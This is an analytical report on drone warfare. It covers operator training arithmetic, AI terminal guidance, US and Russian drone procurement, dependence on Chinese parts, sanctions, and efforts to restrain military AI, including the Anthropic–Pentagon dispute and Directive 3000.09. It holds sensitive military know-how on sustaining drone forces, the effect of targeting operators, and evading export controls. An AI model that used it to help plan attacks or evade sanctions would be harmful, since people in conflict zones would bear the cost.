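Suppose an army wants to keep 40,000 drone operators in the field, and each stays for 12 months before being killed, wounded, promoted or moved. The army then needs 40,000 ÷ 12, or about 3,300, new operators every month. If training takes three months, about 10,000 people are in school at any time. With one instructor for every ten students, the army also needs about 1,000 instructors.

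| Average stay | Training | New operators a month | People in school | Average experience in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 3,300 | 10,000 | 6 months |
| 8 months | 3 months | 5,000 | 15,000 | 4 months |
| 24 months | 3 months | 1,700 | 5,000 | 12 months |
| 12 months | 6 weeks | 3,300 | 5,000 | 6 months |

These figures assume that the force stays the same size, that everyone serves for the same length of time and that every student completes the course. If a fifth of students dropped out, about 4,200 would have to start each month.

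Either keeping operators twice as long or halving their training cuts the number of people in school to 5,000, but keeping them longer also doubles their average experience. An army with limited resources should therefore work first on protecting and retaining its operators, for example by hiding crews better or flying from farther away. This is also why both sides hunt drone crews. Shortening the average stay from 12 months to 8 forces the enemy to train 50% more people and leaves it with less experienced crews.

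Money is a minor obstacle to training operators. A foreign manufacturer told Matlack and Gill that training four reconnaissance pilots cost about €30,000, or €7,500 each. At that price, replacing all 40,000 operators every year would cost €300 million, not counting drones or wages.

### Russia's drone schools

Russia's army had no organized drone training when it invaded in 2022, and volunteers provided it instead. Bondar describes the best-known group, Project Archangel, which the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded that year. It has opened centers in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine, and has trained thousands of people in courses that usually last two to three months. The army's courses can be similar in length. A Russian serviceman said in a report carried by Janes that operators of heavy-lift drones train for around two months. But some contract soldiers get only three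 weeks of training in total before they fight.

The Russian state also gives military training to schoolchildren and students through its Voin Center, which has more than 20 regional branches and runs contests that imitate FPV drone strikes. Graduates of the center should be able to sign contracts with the defense ministry.

Bondar reports that Russia expects to need 1 million drone specialists by 2030, and Matlack and Gill cite a plan to train 1.5 million operators by then. The first figure covers civilian jobs, and both are better evidence of Russia's ambition than of what its schools can deliver.

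The size of Russia's drone forces is a better guide. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, put them at about 80,000 people in January 2026 (Euromaidan Press, *Syrskyi*, 2026) and at 101,000 in early April. He said Russia wanted 165,500 by the end of the year (Hromadske, *Russia planning to expand drone forces to 165,500 by year-end*, 2026). Reaching that goal would take about 7,200 people a month on top of replacements. Syrskyi has reason to stress the threat because he is asking for more drone troops of his own, and his figures include people who do not fly drones.

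Falling standards at the Rubicon center suggest that Russia may be growing its drone forces faster than it can train them. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* reports that Ukraine's campaign to kill Rubicon's operators, which began by August 2025, had greatly reduced the center's effectiveness by early 2026. Those operators also taught, so each death probably left Russia with fewer future pilots as well.

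### Thirty minutes to a day

CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, which suggests that much of this training effort may soon be unnecessary. If operators needed no other training, the army in the example would have about 110 people in school instead of 10,000.

The finding comes from a conversation with one Ukrainian drone instructor, and it probably describes a narrower lesson. Elsewhere CSIS says that learning the autonomous functions takes less than a day on average, at schools that also teach manual flying. Someone who can already fly a drone could easily learn to use a lock-on switch in half an hour.

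Pilots still have a lot to learn to use the VGI-9 guidance module. The pilot flies the drone to the right area by hand while watching a display of radio interference. If jamming gets bad, the pilot switches on a mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot does all of this before finding the target and locking on.

But the software takes over one of the hardest parts of the operator's job. CSIS's interviewees described video that arrives two or three seconds late, and vehicles that cross the drone's path or drive straight at it. Hitting these vehicles by hand takes long practice.

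| Skill | What terminal guidance does to it |
|---|---|
| Steering into a moving target | Mostly removes it |
| Flying through jamming near the target | Mostly removes it |
| Flying to the area | Leaves it, with some help |
| Finding targets and spotting decoys | Leaves it |
| Hiding from enemy drones | Leaves it |
| Repairing and preparing drones | Leaves it, and adds software versions and camera settings to check |
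| Noticing that the software has locked on to the wrong thing | Adds it |
| Recording failures so that engineers can retrain the model | Makes it more important |

Guidance software also can't shorten basic military training, which takes up almost half of a new Ukrainian pilot's preparation. If software halved the eight or nine weeks of drone training, total preparation would fall from about 110 days to about 80. That would be a real saving, but much smaller than the CSIS figure implies.

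The effect could be greater for soldiers who have already finished basic training. After a day of learning to use a guided drone, an infantryman could probably hit a nearby truck that he can see, which used to take weeks of practice. He would still be poorly suited to hunting hidden artillery 15 kilometers away. Easy guidance may therefore let ordinary infantry carry out basic drone strikes, while a smaller group of specialists handles difficult missions.

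If the enemy found a way to fool the guidance software, pilots who had never learned to hit a target by hand would have no other way to do it. Ukrainian schools therefore seem right to teach both methods, even if most students rarely use the manual one in combat.

A drone that chooses its own target, as a few Russian ones now do, needs no pilot, so the judgment rests with whoever planned the mission. A pilot's mistake usually wastes one drone, but a planner who chooses the wrong area can send a whole group of them toward a gas station.

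### F-16s and FPV drones

Ukraine's F-16 fighter jets are almost the opposite case. Western countries began training Ukrainian pilots on them in 2023, and the first jets arrived in the summer of 2024. Many of these pilots could already fly Soviet-designed fighters. The jets also need specialized mechanics and ground crews. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that in 2025 it sent engineers, ground staff and logistics personnel abroad to train alongside pilots of foreign aircraft. Ukraine's own system trained nearly 100 pilot cadets and more than 5,000 certified drone operators that year.

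Flight schools have to teach fighter pilots slowly and in stages, because a student who crashes may die and the air force loses an aircraft worth tens of millions of dollars. Student drone pilots can crash a $500 drone and continue with another one. AI guidance for drones does little to change how slowly fighter pilots must be trained.

F-16 training is much easier to buy than drone training. Dozens of air forces have flown the jet since the 1970s, and much of what an instructor learned five years ago still applies. According to Matlack and Gill, only Ukraine and Russia train drone operators on a large scale, and a drone made today will probably be vulnerable to new countermeasures within six months. Operators can learn the skill quickly, but it soon goes out of date. Ukraine had to go abroad to learn to fly the F-16, but in March 2026 its general staff announced that it would stop sending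 recruits abroad for basic training, mainly because its partners lacked experience of modern war.

### Engineers who see the failures

Engineers need to see how crews use their product. One foreign manufacturer requires all its employees in Ukraine to take the same five-week course as army recruits. The best companies run a 24-hour help line for crews, sort the reported problems and pass them to their designers. Some of their instructors occasionally go to the front with a unit.

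Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, proposes putting AI engineers inside ordinary US Air Force units. Sweeney imagines an engineer who joins a fighter squadron expecting to work on dogfights but finds everyone overloaded with paperwork. The engineer first automates schedules and briefings, then fuel planning, where busy crews rely on rules of thumb that sometimes go wrong, and only later works on tools for use in the air. This is a thought experiment, but it fits the Ukrainian evidence that useful fixes come from watching people work. AI coding agents reduce the programming work, but someone still has to notice problems such as bad fuel planning.

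### Commanders who know what to ask

A commander does not need to write code, but should know to ask what a drone does when it loses its link, when the engineers last retrained the model, and who tested it against current jamming. Steckler suggests that a lack of such knowledge hurt the Pentagon's Replicator program. A committee of the military services chose the aircraft, and some of the officers deciding may have lacked the necessary technical expertise. That may be why the program bought mostly Switchblades.

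Sweeney argues that the Air Force needs a senior AI leader who understands technology, operations and purchasing, and who stays in the job for six to ten years. Officers usually change posts every two or three years, so many leave before they see whether a system they ordered works. A longer term would let them learn from their mistakes, but it would also keep a bad leader in place longer.

### The Pentagon's AI staff

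GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, has the best recent figures on the Pentagon's AI staff. The Pentagon's division for responsible use of AI had only three people in February 2026, and officials expected continued difficulty in filling its seven vacant posts, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished.

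The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February, or 126 for each of the office's three people. The military services do most of the work of applying the rules, so the three do not have to review every use, but they cannot give much help to a department that wants AI in everything it does. The Pentagon can easily afford seven more salaries, so the vacancies must have other causes, perhaps including the reorganization that moved the office in August 2025.

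This is only one small division, and nobody knows how short of AI staff the whole Pentagon is. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier audit, found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. The new audit recommends that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar problems. According to Steckler, the department also lost about 8 percent of its civilian workers in 2025, and much of its institutional knowledge with them.

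### Taking the skill abroad

Much of what a good pilot knows is tacit, so people pass it on best, though software can pass on some of it. *Ukraine is fielding more drone-hunters than ever* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a free simulator now includes two Ukrainian interceptor drones, so that operators can practice before the real ones arrive. Any army could use such a simulator to teach steering, but it would be much less useful for teaching operators to hide from a drone that is hunting them.

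Veterans can teach drone piloting. Katola's *Foreign volunteers retrain as drone operators as Ukraine’s battlefield changes* (2026) reports that some of the Western volunteers who came to Ukraine as infantry are retraining as FPV pilots. Those who survive will take the skill home. Matlack and Gill want Ukrainians to train the instructors of European armies. NATO needs such teachers because it plans to train five times as many drone operators by 2027, according to УНН's *НАТО увеличит подготовку операторов дронов в пять раз к 2027 году*.

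A few instructors could train many pilots. Suppose 20 Ukrainian veterans each teach ten students at a time in three-month courses, and one graduate in ten stays on to teach. The first course produces 200 pilots and the next 400, and after a year the school has trained 3,000. By the fourth course it has 160 instructors, but only 20 of them have fought, and the rest teach what they heard from others.

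Even the 20 veterans would gradually fall behind, because they could no longer spend a few days a month with crews at the front. After a year abroad, they would still be good teachers of flying, teamwork and how to adapt, but their knowledge of jamming would be a year old. An army that imports instructors needs to keep sending them back to the front or replacing them. Denmark has found another way to stay close to the war, announcing in February 2026 a €33 million investment in the Ukrainian forces' own training facilities.

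## Components, procurement and mass production

Good training is wasted if pilots run out of drones, and Ukraine flies about 9,000 a day. Slow buying has proved fixable within a year or so, but dependence on Chinese parts takes much longer to fix. Countries that accept those parts have scaled up fastest, while the United States, which refuses them for its military, has run short despite having money, firms and orders.

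### Five attempts at quantity

| Program | Promise | Result | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator, US | Thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 | Hundreds | Borrowed budgets, slow contracts, expensive aircraft |
| Drone Dominance, US | More than 200,000 small drones by 2027 | 13,440 of the first 22,320 by late August 2026 | Too few parts from outside China |
| LUCAS, US | A cheap long-range attack drone | In combat within a year of its contract | Proven design, small specialist firm |
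| Molniya, Russia | A cheap substitute for the Lancet | About 2,200 launches in September 2025 | Simple design, state money once it had worked |
| Kronshtadt, Russia | Swarms directed by a large drone | No known swarm in service, company near bankruptcy | Dependence on state contracts, sanctions, weak production |

The Pentagon launched Replicator in August 2023 and gave itself 18 to 24 months to field systems cheap enough to lose. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) still gave the goal as "multiple thousands" of systems by August 2025. When the deadline came, officials suggested to DefenseScoop (2025) that troops had received hundreds. The exact number is secret, according to The Washington Times (2025).

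T.S. Allen, who ran Replicator-1 until a few months before its deadline, calls it "mission accomplished" in Maher (2025), *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*. Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more drones were on contract. Counting those drones is generous, since the promise was to deliver drones to soldiers.

Steckler, who interviewed two officials involved, blames the way the Pentagon bought the drones. Replicator had no budget of its own. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, presented this as a way to avoid new bureaucracy, but the money came through the military services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. One office then managed the Switchblade's airframe and another managed its munition. Choosing the Switchblade also reduced the number of drones the program could buy, since one Switchblade costs about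 as much as 200 FPV drones.

LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, went much better. Its maker, SpektreWorks, which may have as few as fifteen employees, reverse-engineered the Iranian Shahed. The company won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 through a Pentagon program for speeding up purchases. Central Command announced a squadron of the drones that December, and LUCAS flew in combat against Iran within a year of the contract.

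LUCAS is good evidence that the Pentagon can buy quickly, but weaker evidence that American industry can build in bulk. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reprints a Pentagon statement in which officials boasted of a "massive surge" of deliveries to Central Command this year. More than 24,000 of the systems delivered were defenses against drones. Only about 1,300 were one-way attack drones, the category that includes LUCAS, and Russia launched more Molniya-2s than that in a single month.

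### Drone Dominance

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance program buys small attack drones through contests called Gauntlets. Military operators fly the entries, and the best firms win orders. The Ukrainian maker SkyFall and its British partner Skycutter won the first contest in early 2026 with the Shrike 10 Fiber, which scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. The Shrike uses a fiber-optic cable to get past jamming, so the winner of the Pentagon's main drone contest did not need AI to do so.

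Firms then had to deliver half their orders within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that after more than five months, the Pentagon's order tracker showed 60 percent delivered and only three of eleven firms finished. Neros, which had specialized in mass production early, finished first and won a bonus order for 2,000 more drones. Skycutter's drones were still awaiting inspection, which could mean a problem with their parts or slow paperwork.

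Roblin thinks the likely cause of the delays is a shortage of motors, batteries, sensors and chips that comply with the American ban on Chinese components. This is a good inference because the delays affected most of the firms at once. Officials knew about the shortage when they designed the program. They placed large orders partly to persuade parts makers to expand, so the plan involved some delay.

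The drones improved quickly between the first contest and the second. sUAS News' *Ukrainian company General Cherry advances to the second stage* (2026) reports that a qualifying round in June cut the field for the second contest from 49 makers to 19. The remaining makers flew 1,858 sorties, and officials said that all 11 models they tested at long distance reached 15 kilometers. In the first contest, only 24 percent had reached 10 kilometers. The qualifying round may explain some of that gain. Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (2026) reports that the Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, with two more full contests to come.

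The first winners delivered about 2,700 drones a month. To have 200,000 by the end of 2027, the Pentagon would have needed about 11,700 a month from September 2026, more than four times as many. An industry with new factories and a guaranteed buyer could reach that rate, but 200,000 drones would last 22 days at Ukraine's rate of use.

### Garage workshops and Kronshtadt

The Molniya ("lightning") drone that Russia went on to mass-produce is a different aircraft from the small drones of the same name in Kronshtadt's planned swarm. According to Bondar, civilian engineers and volunteers developed it in garage workshops, in close contact with soldiers at the front. The first reports of it in combat date from May 2024. The state then paid to expand production and put the company Sudoplatov in charge.

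The Molniya's designers chose foam, plywood and ordinary civilian electronics, so workers could build it with little equipment, and sanctions could block few of its parts. A version with better cameras and a satellite link costs about $5,000. Even at that price, the 2,200 Molniyas Russia launched in September 2025 would have cost $11 million, compared with $20 million for the 400 Lancets it launched that month.

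Kronshtadt depended on government contracts and worked closely with state research institutes. In 2023, two years after it began promoting swarms, it turned to another drone maker for help with the software. Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot down its Orion drone. By August 2025 the company had lost a strategic investor, and its subcontractors were suing it.

This comparison somewhat favors the garage projects, because it leaves out hundreds of little-known others that never won state backing. Kronshtadt was also trying to build large, long-range aircraft, which are much harder to make than a plywood drone and need more foreign parts.

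ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, is a third case, and an established company that succeeded. It also sells drones that inspect pipelines and look for fires. A Lancet operator said an AI feature called "Ira" refines the final approach, and Bondar thinks it is probably IRRA, the software on ZALA's civilian drones. Civilian customers gave ZALA income and data that Kronshtadt lacked. This supports Ding and Dafoe's view that armies gain from a strong civilian industry.

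### Where the parts come from

CEPA estimates that China has 80 to 90 percent of the global drone market. Its control over the supply of drone parts varies widely by component, as does the time other countries would need to replace Chinese parts.

Motors are fairly simple to make. War on the Rocks' *Mapping America's Domestic Drone Supply Chain* (2026) counts 16 American firms that make motors or rotors, though Chinese motors and rotors cost a fraction as much. The magnets inside the motors are harder to acquire. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* cites a US government estimate that China produces about 90 percent of the world's sintered magnets, the type used in drone motors. Western countries let the last stages of production move to China two decades ago because of pollution and cost.

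Drones need little of this material. Each small motor contains 5 to 15 grams of magnet, so a drone with four motors needs 20 to 60 grams. By one estimate, Ukraine aims to build more than 7 million attack drones in 2026, which would require about 140 to 420 tonnes of magnets, or fewer than twenty truckloads. A government could therefore protect itself against a cutoff for a while by buying magnets in advance, as CSIS recommends.

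Batteries are a worse problem because they are bulky, wear out in storage and have a longer supply chain. China processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70 percent of the graphite for batteries. Analysts cited by CEPA think the United States would need at least five years to build enough capacity to meet military demand for one common type of cell.

Cameras and chips come from more places. A few Western factories make the infrared detectors for night vision, and they would need years to expand. China has also restricted exports of germanium, a metal used in thermal sensors. Ordinary chips handle flight control and radio links, and Steckler warns that China is on track to dominate that market too. The processors that run AI models mostly come from American firms such as Nvidia and Qualcomm.

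The number of firms is a poor measure of how much a country can build, because a firm that makes a hundred motors a month counts the same as one that makes a million. The War on the Rocks count also relied partly on companies' own claims that they follow the rules. The three leading American makers of small multirotor drones together produced about 48,000 a year in mid-2025, according to *Drones*, Tollast's (2025) study for the British think tank RUSI, while Ukraine flies that many in five days.

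### What refusing Chinese parts costs

One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because of the ban on Chinese components. Tollast found that some substitutes cost up to 10 times as much. The US Army's 2026 budget request supports the lower figure, with a set of six FPV drones, a controller and goggles priced at $34,846, or about $5,800 per drone. That is about 12 times the price of a $500 drone, though the difference would be smaller without the accessories.

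Wages account for only a small part of the gap of several thousand dollars between Ukrainian and American drone prices. A worker at one Ukrainian electronics firm earns about $500 a month, and a comparable American earns over $5,000. If a drone takes five hours to assemble and each worker works 160 hours a month, labor costs about $16 in Ukraine and $156 in the United States. The $140 difference matters for a $500 drone, but most of the price gap comes from parts, small production runs and the cost of proving where each part came from.

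Larger orders have already narrowed the cost gap. Roblin reported in August 2026 that American firms were approaching Russian and Ukrainian unit costs, and that the remaining problem was getting enough parts. In August the Pentagon also conditionally backed the drone maker PDW with $820 million to expand parts production, according to TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts*.

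### How far Ukraine depends on China

Sources seem to disagree about how much Ukraine depends on China for its drones. CSIS writes that "every drone involved in the war in Ukraine depends on China." Steckler says only that Ukraine cannot yet do entirely without Chinese parts, and notes that it is building up its own parts industry. Tollast thinks Chinese restrictions may not threaten Ukraine's supply of cheap drones in the near term.

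All three can be right, because people measure dependence differently. Suppose, using invented but plausible prices, that a Ukrainian firm builds a $500 drone. It buys a finished camera and video transmitter from China for $90. Ukrainian firms make everything else, but they use $120 worth of Chinese battery cells, chips, magnets and carbon fiber.

| Question | Answer for this drone |
|---|---|
| What share of the drones do Chinese firms assemble? | None |
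| What share of the price goes to Chinese makers of finished components? | 18% ($90) |
| What share goes to China once materials and small parts are included? | 42% ($210) |
| Would production stop if all Chinese supplies did? | Yes, until the firm found substitutes |

A minister who calls the drone Ukrainian-made is referring to the top row, while CSIS is referring to the bottom one. The percentages in between are a poor guide to how much pressure China could apply. If magnets account for $10, or 2 percent of the price, and no one else can supply them, a cutoff can stop production of the whole drone. A $90 camera matters less if a Taiwanese one would fit. The most useful figure would be the number of months Ukraine could keep building drones after a cutoff, which depends on its stocks and on how fast its engineers can redesign the drone to use other parts.

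### What China's restrictions achieved

The clearest test came in late 2024, when China stopped selling batteries to Skydio, the American drone maker. CEPA says Beijing was punishing the company for working with Taiwan. Skydio had to ration batteries, but it has since apparently stabilized its supply and committed $3.5 billion over five years to American manufacturing. The restriction caused a temporary shortage and gave Skydio and Washington a strong reason to find other suppliers.

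China has also limited or closely checked Ukraine's access to magnets, while more drone parts flow to Russia. Ukraine's output has still kept growing. The country planned to buy 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025 and aims to build many more this year. Output might have grown faster without the restrictions, and China has not tried a complete cutoff. That would hurt the Chinese firms that sell to Ukraine and might push other countries to build their own plants.

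The American ban is the best available indication of what a cutoff would do, since it forces firms to work without most Chinese components. It has raised prices and caused months of delay. A real cutoff could be worse. War on the Rocks reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had only just closed a loophole for motors in its list of approved drones, and the United States still relies on China for batteries and rare earths. According to CSIS, the Pentagon often cannot see who supplies its subcontractors, so it may discover some of its dependence only when deliveries stop.

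### What sanctions on Russia achieved

Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a public database of electronics from Russian weapons. In January 2026 it listed more than 5,350 parts. Bondar and her colleagues at CSIS picked out 705 that came from drones and could support onboard AI.

| Type of part | Number | Share from US-based firms |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | 57% |
| Memory | 122 | 69% |
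| Sensors | 118 | 38% |
| All | 705 | About 56% |

Firms based in China account for less than 9 percent. Bondar left out motors, batteries and frames, so this is consistent with the figures on China's dominance. China matters here mainly as a route for restricted electronics to reach Russia. After 2022, direct exports of these electronics from Western countries to Russia fell sharply, while shipments from China and Hong Kong rose. By 2024, India was reportedly the second-largest supplier of restricted technology to Russia.

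The 705 parts are good evidence that some components get past sanctions, but not of how many. The list depends on which wrecks Ukrainians recovered and which markings they could read. It gives the country where a company is headquartered, but the chip may have been made elsewhere. It also includes any processor that could in theory run AI, even if the drone used it for something simpler. Some parts may have been in Russian warehouses before the invasion, but not the Nvidia Jetson Orin computers in the V2U and in a Shahed, because Nvidia began selling the Orin series only after it began.

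Sanctions probably raised the price of these computers, since Russian buyers have to pay intermediaries who run legal risks. Parts recovered from wrecks do not show what buyers paid, but the price at which guidance would stop saving money can be estimated. If guidance raises an ordinary pilot's hit rate from 15 to 75 percent, the module for a $500 drone would have to cost $2,000 before guided drones cost as much per hit as unguided ones. The price of a $300 module would have to rise almost sevenfold to reach that point. Even if guidance raised the hit rate only to 45 percent, the price would have to more than triple.

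The delay from sanctions also seems to have been short. Russia has used self-targeting drones more widely than Ukraine, whose firms can buy the same Nvidia computers legally. Russia's greater tolerance for civilian deaths explains part of that lead, so sanctions may still have delayed Russia by some months.

Evidence of a loss of quality is stronger away from the front. Bondar finds that sanctions have held back Russia's AI industry by limiting its access to advanced chips. In its national strategy, Moscow all but gives up on competing in frontier models and plans to adapt foreign ones. It hopes to expand its AI computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030. Despite the controls, Indian companies reportedly shipped Russia advanced servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips and other high-performance parts. But data centers are harder to supply than drones, because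 a data center needs thousands of such chips and years of maintenance, while a drone needs one small computer that only has to work until the drone detonates.

Sanctions also changed what Russian engineers build. The Molniya's designers used common civilian parts partly because these are hard to block. This made the drones cruder, but also cheaper and easier to produce in bulk. Russian engineers learn to avoid restricted parts with each round of controls, so the next round will probably have less effect.

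### Why ordinary parts are hard to control

Suppose Russia wants 10,000 small computers a year, and the world buys a million of the same model for robots, cameras and factory machines. Russia's share is 1 percent, small enough to go unnoticed among ordinary orders. Now suppose it wants a machine for making advanced chips, of which the world buys fifty a year. The maker knows every customer, so a missing machine would be obvious. Its own engineers also have to install the machine, and it can refuse to send spare parts.

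How hard a part is to acquire depends more on how many buyers it has than on how advanced it is. Small AI computers are sophisticated, but thousands of shops and distributors sell them and rarely know who will use them. A buyer who cannot get one model can often switch to another with a few weeks of engineering. Blocking the whole category would mean limiting what hobbyists, farmers and car makers around the world can buy, which would cost Western firms far more than it would cost Russia.

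Some mass-market products, such as Starlink terminals, are still easy to control because they need a continuing service, but an Nvidia board keeps working without its maker's permission.

Controls also do the most harm to buyers who follow the rules. Skydio bought its batteries in its own name, so China could identify it and cut off its supply. American law also stops a firm that supplies the military from quietly buying Chinese cells through a trader in another country, which Russia's purchasing agents are willing to do. If the United States and China each cut off the other's drone makers, the American ones would probably suffer more in the first year or two, even though American firms make better processors.

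## Attempts at control through suppliers, rules and treaties

Export controls have not kept small AI computers out of Russian drones. Other attempts at restraint target the software or how it is used. A company can refuse to sell a model, a military can require high-level approval before it fields an autonomous weapon, and governments can negotiate a treaty. None of these has yet stopped a major military from using AI in a way it was determined to. A supplier came closest to inconveniencing one, and only because the Pentagon had not yet cleared any other supplier.

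| Attempt | Part it acted on | Who could act | How the other side got round it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google leaves Maven, 2018 | Model and engineers | Google's staff and managers | Hired other firms | Google banned weapons work until 2025 |
| Anthropic's limits on Claude, 2026 | Model | Anthropic | Cleared more suppliers, rewrote contract terms | Refusing became more expensive |
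| US Directive 3000.09 | Doctrine and testing | Senior Pentagon officials | Exemptions, waivers, a rewrite | Some weapons need two high-level approvals |
| Legal review of weapons | Doctrine | Each state's own lawyers | Secrecy, narrow questions | Lawyers can attach conditions |
| UN talks | Doctrine | Any one member state | The consensus rule | Drafting continues until 2028 |
| REAIM summits | Doctrine | Nobody | Not signing | A shared vocabulary |

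### Google's departure from Maven

In Project Maven, Google helped the Pentagon's software recognize objects in drone video. The company called the work non-offensive because analysts would review whatever the software flagged. In a 2018 protest letter, employees argued that Google should stay out of the business of war and warned that the project would damage its brand and its ability to recruit. In June 2018 Google announced that it would let the contract lapse the following year. It also published principles that ruled out building weapons but left it free to sell the military other services.

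The employees had leverage because few people could then build good image recognition, and Google needed to keep them more than it needed one modest contract. The Pentagon hired other firms, above all Palantir, and Maven became the targeting system that Central Command used against Iran, so the withdrawal did not prevent what the employees feared. The withdrawal may have delayed the project by some months, but nobody can separate that delay from the program's general slowness.

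The effect on Google lasted longer. It kept its ban on weapons work until February 2025, when it removed the ban from its principles. But it had already resumed work for the Pentagon by 2022, when it won a share of a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. A protest like the one in 2018 would achieve less today, at least for this kind of software, because anyone can now download a good object detector.

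### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic wanted military work, unlike the protesters at Google. It signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and for a time it was the only frontier-model developer cleared for the Pentagon's most secret networks. It asked for assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, but the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

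Anthropic argued that today's models are too unreliable to run weapons without a person, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do. The Pentagon held that a vendor should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Both had a reasonable point. A developer knows better than a general where its model fails, but a government, unlike a company's managers, can be voted out.

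After the talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies on February 27, 2026, to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered his department to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to bar defense contractors from working with it. Governments normally use such labels against suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit.

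Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks. It said the deal included limits much like Anthropic's, although it had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" wording. The Pentagon still used Claude in the first strikes on Iran, but by May it had eight cleared suppliers.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because it had relied on two separate legal designations. A federal judge in San Francisco struck one down on August 27 (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued integration into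 its systems a national-security risk covered by the law.

That was the latest known ruling as of early December. Anthropic said in September that it was considering further review, so the restrictions could still be overturned. It is unclear how much the Pentagon still uses Claude.

The two limits were narrower than they appeared in the public argument. In the Iran campaign, people approved the targets that Claude helped rank, so no weapon acted by itself. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits, they would not have restricted the software's part in the strike on the school in Minab. They also could not have affected Russia's self-targeting drones, which run free vision models.

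### How the government guarded against another refusal

On June 5 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSPM-11. The headline of Freedberg (2026), *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, sums up how the defense press read it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, explains that the memorandum bars companies from disabling, degrading or materially changing a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, and must bring in rival suppliers quickly so that no single firm becomes a choke point.

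Adding suppliers weakens a refusal more than the other two measures do. Suppose each firm independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing a particular use. With one supplier, the military has a 50 percent chance of being refused. With eight, it goes without only if all of them refuse, and the chance of that is 0.5^8, or about 0.4 percent.

| Chance that each firm refuses | One supplier | Two suppliers | Eight suppliers |
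|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4% | under 0.001% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 43% |

Real firms watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. A firm that saw Anthropic lose its contracts is less likely to refuse, while a scandal could push several to refuse at once. Still, the bottom row shows that firms would have to agree very broadly to block a use. Even if nine in ten objected, a military with eight suppliers would more often than not find a willing one.

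A company that stops selling AI models to the Pentagon keeps some influence because it can withhold future versions. A model already installed on a classified network can run without its maker's permission, unlike a Starlink terminal. But the Pentagon wants new frontier models within 30 days of release, and contract clauses about existing systems can't get it the next version.

The memorandum also prohibits unlawful domestic surveillance. This only partly meets Anthropic's second limit, because the company was worried about surveillance that the law might permit. Nguyen criticizes the memorandum for not settling whether the laboratory, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides where to draw the line. He thinks Congress should decide.

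### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A commander who chooses the area, the hours and the type of target before launch may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody can communicate with the weapon afterward.

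The rule gets its force from its approval procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Before fielding, the officials must confirm that testers tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that operators can understand it and switch it off.

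Many systems never reach these officials. The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Choosing a particular formation of tanks counts as selecting a target, but choosing "any tank of this model" does not.

| System | Status under the directive | Two senior approvals? |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Semi-autonomous, because the pilot picks the target | No |
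| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator watches | Autonomous, but exempt as local defense against materiel | No |
| Automatic jammer that affects only equipment | Exempt as non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |
| Drone that searches an area for any vehicle of a given type | Autonomous | Yes |
| Targeting software such as Maven | Probably not a weapon system | No |

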